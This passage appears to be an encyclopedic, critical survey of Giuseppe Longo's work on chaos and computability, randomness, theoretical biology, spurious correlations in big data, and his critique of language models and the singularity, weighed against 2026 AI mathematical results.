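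The journal *Intellectica* published comments on Longo's paper along with his reply. Daniel Kayser pointed out that a complicated program is also unpredictable in practice. Longo answered that a practical difficulty differs from an impossibility in principle, and that Turing had made the same distinction. Jacques Pitrat objected that real programs often fail to repeat because of bugs, breakdowns, changing surroundings or a physical source of noise. Longo granted this, but replied that programmers work to remove such accidents, whereas unpredictability is part of the theory of chaotic systems. He said that a computer with a physical source of random numbers is a different machine. That reply narrows his claim considerably, because many ordinary processors now contain one. The physicist Mioara Mugur-Schächter largely supported him, and asked how anyone would set up the experiment and define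 the behaviour to compare.

The shadowing lemma is a better defence of simulation. For certain chaotic systems, it guarantees that every computed trajectory, rounding errors included, has an exact trajectory that stays close to it. The simulation therefore approximates a true solution of the equations, though usually one that starts from a slightly different point.

Longo replies that the lemma works in one direction only, because an exact trajectory need not have a computed one close to it. A computer that stores x with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many values available, so when it iterates x → 4x(1−x), it must eventually return to an earlier value and then repeat the same cycle. Almost all exact trajectories never repeat. The lemma also fails for some systems. Longo is right on both points, but the lemma is often enough for studying a system's typical behaviour rather than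 its state at a given moment. Longo himself calls such simulations indispensable and considers them good qualitative images of chaotic motion.

### Two definitions of randomness

Longo calls a classical process random when it is deterministic but unpredictable, like a throw of dice. Mathematicians have defined this idea precisely for infinite trajectories. In the definition from George Birkhoff's work, a trajectory is random if the average of any quantity along it equals that quantity's average over the whole space. For example, a random trajectory of x → 4x(1−x) spends half its time below 1/2.

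Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s as random if it passes every statistical test that a program could carry out. The sequence 010101… fails, because a program can test for alternation. To compare the two ideas, one can turn a trajectory into a sequence by writing 0 whenever x is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas, working partly with Péter Gács, proved that the two kinds of randomness coincide in suitable systems. Longo reports that the algorithmic kind here is Claus-Peter Schnorr's variant, which requires a sequence to pass somewhat fewer tests. The theorem supports an analogy Longo drew in 2001 between Gödel's incompleteness and Henri Poincaré's discovery that three bodies attracting one another can move unpredictably. No program can generate a random sequence, so unpredictability in physics corresponds to a strong form of incomputability.

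The correspondence holds only for infinite sequences, while a real pendulum soon becomes unpredictable. No finite set of measurements could show that a process is random in this sense. Longo also hopes the theory of algorithms will help explain how classical and quantum randomness differ, but he calls this a wild conjecture.

### Organisms as lasting transitions

Longo objects to describing DNA as a program because he treats variation as basic to biology. A cell is never identical to the cell it came from, whereas programmers want a program to do the same thing every time. He points out that about half of all conceptions in mammals fail before birth, which would be a very poor record for software. The figure alone doesn't settle the matter, since a good program can also fail on unreliable hardware. He argues more generally that biologists shouldn't treat variation as error, because it lets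 some offspring survive when conditions change.

With Bailly, he turned to phase transitions for a physical idea that would fit such a system. In hot iron the atoms' magnetic directions are disordered, and when the iron cools below a certain temperature they line up. Exactly at the transition, what happens in one place can affect places at any distance, so each part depends on the whole. Physicists call this state critical. Bailly and Longo used the term "extended criticality" for their proposal that an organism stays in a critical state throughout its life, over a range of temperatures, pressures and other conditions.

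In physics the transition happens at a single value. Renormalization, the standard mathematics for it, relies on that, so extending the point into a range means giving up renormalization. In his CV Longo describes the work as "only in part mathematical and largely conceptual". He and the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil later reviewed measurements of how the rhythms and shapes of organisms change with scale. They noted that the fractal dimensions, which describe how a shape fills space, are not constant. This fits the idea that organisms keep changing their organisation, but it could have many other causes and does not specifically test extended criticality.

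Bailly and Longo's other proposal, from 2009, was anti-entropy, a measure of how complex an organism is, including its forms, functions and kinds of cells. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and in 1944 Erwin Schrödinger suggested that organisms maintain their order by feeding on "negative entropy". Negative entropy cancels out an equal amount of entropy, but anti-entropy is a separate quantity and doesn't. A growing embryo produces entropy as it gives off heat and anti-entropy as its cells specialise. If anti-entropy is zero, Bailly and Longo's equations reduce to those of ordinary thermodynamics.

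They applied the idea to an argument from Stephen Jay Gould's book *Full House*. Gould held that evolution has no drive towards complexity. Life began close to the minimum, with bacteria, so random variation could spread in only one direction. Most living things stayed simple, while a thin tail became more complex. Bailly and Longo described this as diffusion. The simplest equation of this kind is

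∂m/∂t = D ∂²m/∂K² + αm

where m is the biomass at complexity K and time t. The term with D spreads biomass towards greater complexity, and the term with α makes it grow. The resulting curve has the shape of Gould's.

This is a weak test, because Gould drew his curve mainly to illustrate an argument, and almost any diffusion that starts at a wall gives a peak near the wall and a thin tail. The match shows that anti-entropy is compatible with Gould's account, but not that biologists need the concept. Bailly and Longo also estimated how complexity grows in the embryo of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and compared the estimate with data. That comparison is closer to measurement, since biologists have traced the worm's development cell by cell, but it covers one species and depends on how complexity is scored. Longo calls the approach preliminary in one place and a firm result in another. In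 *The Human Face of Computing*, he says the paper is his least quoted and the one he would save if all the others were destroyed.

In 2011 Bailly, Longo and Montévil gave biological time a second dimension, shaped like a circle, for internal rhythms such as heartbeat and breathing. A mouse's heart beats much faster than an elephant's, but their hearts beat roughly the same number of times over a lifetime. The circle represents these counts separately from clock time. Montévil used the scheme to simulate heart rhythms. So far it only represents known regularities, and Longo concedes that the geometry may not make physical sense.

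### Evolution and its space of possibilities

Before physicists can write a law of motion, they have to choose the quantities that describe a system. For a planet these are position and momentum, and for a gas they can be pressure, volume and temperature. All possible combinations of their values make up the phase space, and the law determines a path through it. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Longo, Montévil and Kauffman argue that evolution has no fixed phase space, so no law of this kind can determine its course. Stuart Kauffman, an American theoretical biologist, had independently reached a similar view.

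Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish float at a given depth without effort. In their account, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac of air and water that could evolve into an organ for controlling buoyancy. Buoyancy control was a new function, and a biologist describing the earlier fish would have had no reason to include it among the relevant quantities.

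The swim bladder also created a new place to live, and a worm or bacterium might evolve to live only there. Natural selection favoured the bladder because it helped fish to float, not because it could house a worm. The bladder makes such a worm possible but doesn't cause it to evolve, since that also takes mutations and selection. Longo and colleagues call this enablement.

They then argue that nobody could list all the existing human features that might gain a new use in the next three million years, because nobody could list all the future environments or know when the list was complete. Without the list of features, they say, one can't write the equations of evolution. They add that one can't state the conditions for solving them either, because the niches that selection depends on are also new.

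The paper addresses several cases in physics that look similar. The number of particles in a gas may vary, and in quantum field theory new particles can appear. But physicists know in advance what kinds of particle can appear, and a new electron has the same properties as any other. A glass reaches only a few of its possible arrangements, and which ones it reaches depends on its cooling history, but all the arrangements belong to one known space. A protein chain of 200 amino acids can take about 10²⁶⁰ forms, far more than could have formed since the universe began, but one can still describe all of them in advance.

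A physicist might object that fish consist of atoms, which have a phase space of their own. Longo and colleagues answer that one can't tell from a list of atomic positions what an organ is for, and that selection acts on whole organisms. They accept that physics can explain how an existing heart works. Longo adds that anyone is welcome to try reducing the new concepts to physics, but that physicists often made progress by inventing new quantities. The founders of thermodynamics, for instance, worked with pressure and temperature and ignored particles.

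This is a good defence of using biological concepts, but it doesn't establish that no law exists. Even if nobody can list the possibilities, it takes a further argument to show that no law determines them, and the paper supports the claim about the list mostly with examples in hindsight. A law might also predict general features of evolution without naming each new organ. The paper mentions that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently, which suggests that some outcomes are more predictable than others. It also allows biologists to use a fixed phase space for a limited question, as population geneticists do when they calculate how a gene spreads. No experiment has tested the general claim, and it is hard to see what observation would refute it. Kauffman and Longo later applied the claim to economics with Roger Koppl and Teppo Felin, in an article that won its journal's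 prize for the best paper of 2015.

### Three principles for organisms

Longo's work with Soto and Sonnenschein at Tufts brought him closer to the laboratory. In 2016 they and several colleagues, including Montévil and the philosopher Matteo Mossio, proposed three principles for a theory of organisms. They published them in a special issue that Soto and Longo edited with the physiologist Denis Noble, and the titles in Longo's list of publications name all three:

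- **The default state:** cells proliferate, with variation, and move about unless something restrains them.
- **Organization:** the parts of an organism depend on one another for their continued existence. The heart keeps the lungs supplied with blood, for example, and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen.
- **Variation:** organisms keep changing, and no organ or organism ever develops in exactly the same way twice.

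The default state is analogous to inertia in physics. A moving body keeps moving unless a force acts on it, so physicists explain changes in motion, not motion itself. Similarly, biologists would have to explain why a cell stops dividing. The usual view is that most cells in an animal rest until a signal triggers division. The difference matters for cancer, which Soto and Sonnenschein see as a breakdown in the relations between cells in a tissue, not a fault that begins inside a single cell.

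Of the three principles, this one is the easiest to test, because researchers can grow animal cells without adding growth factors and see whether they divide. But the two sides could still disagree about the result. If the cells divide only after researchers add a substance, one side may call the substance a signal to divide, and the other may call it food.

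## Writing on digital technology and AI since 2012

Since becoming emeritus in 2012, Longo has written more and more for readers outside mathematics and biology, and about computers as well as nature. *Le cauchemar de Prométhée* ("Prometheus's Nightmare", 2023) is a book on the sciences and their limits, and the public radio station France Culture interviewed him for an hour about those limits. *L'empire numérique* ("The Digital Empire", 2025) is a critical study of digital technology written with the philosopher Jean Lassègue, who works on writing systems. The two also published a paper in 2012 on Turing's comparison between mechanism and writing. According to Inalco's *AI, society and cultural sciences*, Longo is now looking for alternatives to governing people and nature by algorithms.

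Longo is also co-president of the Association des amis de la génération Thunberg, named after the climate activist Greta Thunberg. In 2020 he contributed to a book, edited by the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, of replies to Thunberg and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. He also has ties to ENSSER, the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility. The network has publicised Longo's *The Evil of Banality* (2025), an essay for a Cornell series on AI and the humanities. In March 2026 it posted Lucas Wirl's *Le numérique à l’épreuve du vivant, avec Giuseppe Longo*, a video interview about *Le cauchemar de Prométhée*.

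Some of this public writing applies Longo's view that DNA isn't a program, which would mean that editing it isn't like correcting a line of code. In 2023 he called for a "scientific precautionary principle" for new genetically modified organisms. He also titled his review of a book on gene editing "Programming Evolution: a Crack in Science".

### Digital technology as alphabetic writing

Lassègue and Longo begin *L'empire numérique* by describing how a computer manipulates characters. A program is a string of characters that changes other strings, and those strings can be programs too. When a programmer types "x = 2 + 3", a compiler rewrites the line as simpler instructions, which end up as 0s and 1s in the computer's memory. Lassègue and Longo conclude that digital technology is above all a form of alphabetic writing in which text rewrites text.

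They quote Leibniz at the front of the book. He reasoned that if letters can express all human knowledge, one could calculate the size of a work containing everything that anyone could ever know. With 30 signs and 2,000 characters to a page, there are 30²⁰⁰⁰ possible pages. But a collection of them all would also contain every falsehood and a great deal of gibberish, so a reader would already need to know a lot to tell which pages to believe.

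The authors object to the step from "we can encode this" to "this is code". They see this step in the ideas that a computer could contain human intelligence in encoded form and that an embryo develops by following a program written in its DNA. They argue that people invented writing and calculation, and that the success of these inventions is no reason to think that nature consists of them.

This is a good argument against inferring that something is made of code because it can be encoded. Nobody concludes from a digital photograph of a mountain that the mountain consists of pixels. But the argument doesn't show that nature contains no codes. Cells translate triplets of DNA letters into amino acids according to a nearly universal table, which biologists discovered by experiment. Whether an embryo runs a program is a question for biology, not for the history of the alphabet.

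Lassègue and Longo acknowledge the benefits of computers. They wrote parts of the book remotely, working on a shared text during video calls, and they credit digital tools with immense help in medical diagnosis, astronomy and climate forecasting. They also recall that for most of history the alternative to machines was slavery. In their view, mechanisation helped make forced labour illegitimate, although digital industry has produced its own exploited and often invisible workforce. They add that people may have good reasons to welcome digital justice and schooling where courts are corrupt or teachers scarce, and that two academics from wealthy countries could easily overlook those reasons.

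### Patterns that size alone guarantees

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) set out to refute mathematically Chris Anderson's claim that scientific theory had come to an end. Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, wrote in 2008, "With enough data, the numbers speak for themselves", and argued that researchers could therefore use correlations without explaining them.

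They first ask how often the past repeats itself. In a large class of systems, almost every state eventually comes back, but the average wait is the inverse of the state's probability. Suppose one of two urns holds 100 numbered balls, and every second someone picks a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. All the balls will return to the first urn after about 2¹⁰⁰ seconds on average, some three trillion times the age of the universe. Someone who tries to predict a complicated system by looking for a close match in its records may therefore never find one.

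Their main argument comes from Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in anything large enough. For example, at any party of six people, either three all know each other or three are all strangers. One guest, Anna, must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. If she knows three, then either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with her, or all three are strangers to one another. The same reasoning works if three are strangers to her. A party of five can avoid both kinds of trio if the guests sit at a round table and each knows only the two neighbours.

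Frank Ramsey's theorem extends this to groups of any size and to any number of relations. Bartel van der Waerden proved a related theorem about sequences. If someone marks each of nine consecutive months as good or bad for sales, in any way, three good months or three bad ones will fall at equal intervals. An analyst might take them for a cycle, but they would be there even if the marks came from tossing a coin.

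Longo had already worked on a related result, the Paris–Harrington theorem, at Berkeley in 1980. It strengthens Ramsey's theorem by requiring the uniform group to be large compared with the numbers in it. If the smallest member is 5, the group must have at least five members. As MathWorld's *Paris-Harrington Theorem* explains, the theorem cannot be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic but can be proved easily in second-order arithmetic, a richer system.

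The guaranteed patterns are small. Six equally spaced months of the same kind become certain only after 1,132 months, or 94 years, and few analysts would treat six months in 94 years as a law. Ramsey's groups grow just as slowly. An argument Paul Erdős published in 1947 implies that a group of a billion people could contain no 60 who all know each other and no 60 who are all strangers.

Calude and Longo also argue that most correlations are spurious, which they define as appearing in a randomly generated database. They call a string of digits random if no program much shorter than the string can produce it, and show by counting that nearly all long strings are random in this sense. Fewer than one in 10⁸² strings of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6%, a typical saving for compression software. But their count treats all possible strings equally, and real databases aren't a fair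 sample of them, so it doesn't follow that most correlations in actual data are spurious. A century of temperature readings, for example, compresses well because summers are warm and winters cold.

In practice, chance correlations become a problem because so many pairs of variables are compared. A database with 1,000 unrelated variables has 499,500 pairs, and about 500 of them will pass a test that an unrelated pair has a one in a thousand chance of passing. The usual remedy is to test those 500 again on fresh data, where on average 0.5 would pass.

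Fresh data can't remove a correlation that is stable but misleading. Calude and Longo cite a survey of 56,000 students in which the heavier drinkers had lower grades. A second survey would probably find the same thing without showing whether drinking lowers grades or struggling students drink more, which a university would need to know if it wanted to raise grades. The old point that correlation doesn't establish causation is a better reply to Anderson than Ramsey's theorem is, and it applies to databases of any size.

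Pawliuk and Waddell (2019), in *Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, turned the argument into a method of measurement. In a large group, at least about a quarter of all trios must be uniform, meaning all related or all unrelated, so they count only the surplus as potentially meaningful. They applied this method to 16 votes by the 435 members of the US House of Representatives in 1984 and found patterns far beyond chance. A surplus can also arise by chance, since about 52% of trios will be uniform if 80% of pairs are related purely at random, so Pawliuk and Waddell also compare their data with random graphs.

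### Hurricanes and language models

Longo applied his distinction between emergence and novelty to LLMs in a 2025 essay, *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*. It is one of twenty contributions on AI in *Penser l'intelligence artificielle* (Alombert, Leveau-Vallier and Loreaux, 2025). The essay starts with how a model chooses words. After "Marie's favourite dish is", the model gives "pizza" a higher probability than "wood". If it always took the most probable word, it would answer the same question the same way every time. Developers therefore let it choose at random, either among a fixed number of the most likely words or among the most likely words whose probabilities add up to a set total. Longo thinks they did this to create an illusion of creativity.

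He describes the rest of the process as a search through an enormous graph of human sentences for the best-connected words and the shortest paths between them. Longo compares the unexpected text produced by this mixture of optimisation and chance to a hurricane forming in moving air. Nobody can predict a hurricane's exact shape, but he sees nothing creative in it. In his view, people find meaning in the text as they might see an elephant in a cloud.

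In Longo's view, producing something new involves a history and a risk. A jazz singer who changes a few notes of a standard might lose her audience, and her sense of that risk shapes what she invents. Astronomers who looked at the planets from the Sun's point of view could not have deduced that perspective from the data. The people who wrote a model's training text also wrote in particular situations, but their sentences are interchangeable in the mathematics.

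Longo is right about the probabilities and the random choice, but not about the graph. An LLM calculates probabilities from billions of numbers, called weights, rather than looking up sentences in a database. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next piece of text better. The finished model can calculate probabilities even for sentences that nobody has ever written. Random choice also has a more ordinary purpose than the one Longo gives, because always taking the most likely word tends to produce repetitive text.

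His account also covers only the first stage of training. Developers then train models on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answer is better. They then have models attempt problems in mathematics or programming many times, and strengthen whatever led to correct solutions. Unlike a hurricane, a model trained this way has been shaped by success and failure. This training also matters for Longo's claim that LLMs impose averages, a kind of mechanised common sense, because learning from checked solutions doesn't push a model towards the average of what people wrote and can teach it methods that few people use.

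Longo could reply that developers choose the goals and fix the vocabulary in advance, so the space of possibilities never changes, whereas in evolution it does. But the Latin alphabet is fixed too, and people have written new theories in it. The novelty has to lie in what the words mean, and for Longo meaning begins with a body that acts in space.

He traces even mathematics back to such acts. In Longo, Sarti and Zalamea's *In dialogo* (2025), he points to cave paintings at Altamira and Lascaux that consist only of outlines. A real bison has no line around it, so Longo counts drawing one and showing it to others as a geometrical invention. In *Le bébé, l’alphabet, l’IA*, a talk for teenagers, Bossière, Lassègue and Longo look for the beginnings of meaning earlier still, in the rhythms and silences between a parent and a feeding baby.

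### Can a language model prove a theorem?

Citing a 2023 paper by Reinhard Oldenburg, Longo also makes the more easily tested claim that LLMs can't produce proofs by contradiction, in which one assumes the opposite of a statement and derives something impossible. He thinks such proofs need paths through the graph that are too long for current methods, and wonders whether any method could handle them.

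Proofs by contradiction can be short. To prove that √2 is not a fraction, suppose it equals p/q in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even. Write p = 2r, which gives q² = 2r², so q is even too. This contradicts the assumption that p/q was in lowest terms. A model can also write out a longer proof one step at a time and use each step in the next, so no single calculation has to cover the whole argument.

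The results of 2026 refute most of the claim. In November OpenAI, whose GPT models are LLMs, released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. This rules out every essentially faster method, so the proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that one exists, however its steps are arranged. Some logicians reserve the name "proof by contradiction" for arguments that establish a positive statement by refuting its negation. But both kinds of argument derive an impossibility from an assumption, so a limit on the length of the path would block both.

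In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the blogger djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples, which might be found by searching, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

These proofs also create a difficulty for Longo's wider view. He writes that any new mathematical proof generally requires new concepts and structures. Either machines have now produced some, or many important proofs need no new concepts and mathematics is more mechanical than he believes. He could say that a concept is new only when it has meaning for someone with a body and a history, but then no achievement by a machine could count against him, and his claim would no longer imply anything about what machines can do.

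Incompleteness doesn't support the argument either. Longo points to theorems about numbers, such as Paris–Harrington, that the usual axioms of arithmetic can't prove and that mathematicians prove by reasoning about infinity or geometry. But Paris–Harrington can be proved in second-order arithmetic, which is also a formal system, so a computer can check the proof. Longo's better point is that people had to make sense of infinite sets before anyone wrote down axioms for them.

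Some evidence supports Longo on the choice of questions and points of view. People posed the 100 problems on djbinder's list, and solving a famous problem is different from seeing, as Copernicus did, that astronomers should describe the planets differently. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This fits Longo's description of recombination better than the proofs do. It doesn't show that the models fail because they lack bodies, since different training might correct the same faults and plenty of human research also reuses old ideas.

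### The singularity, study and wages

Longo's political argument concerns what people come to believe. He calls the "singularity", the moment when a machine becomes more intelligent than a human, a myth. Anderson said that science was no longer necessary. According to Longo, enthusiasts for the singularity add that study isn't necessary either, because machines will answer every question. He imagines people spending their days on the sofa, watching television series, playing video games and giving orders to all-knowing robots.

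Longo thinks employers benefit when workers expect a machine to replace them, because those workers will accept lower pay. Machines that assist workers, he argues, can instead raise their skills and so their wages. He sees the publicity around the computer victories at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 as a lesson to young people that they should take whatever job and pay they can get, since a machine can beat even the champions. He extends the argument to politics, where he sees rich promoters of the singularity funding leaders who speak in slogans and make a virtue of ignorance.

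Longo offers no wage data, but the effect he describes doesn't depend on the singularity being a myth. Workers lose bargaining power when an employer can credibly threaten to use a machine instead, and the threat is more credible if the machine can do the job. The advances of 2026 therefore make his worry about wages more pressing, but they weaken his case that the machines are overrated. His chess example also partly counts against his argument, since people still study the game decades after computers became unbeatable at it.

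Longo's proposals are general. He wants people to criticise the alliance he sees between authoritarian politics and technology, from the United States to China. He also wants them to build a new understanding of the world together with the machines, starting with the machines' role in the economy.
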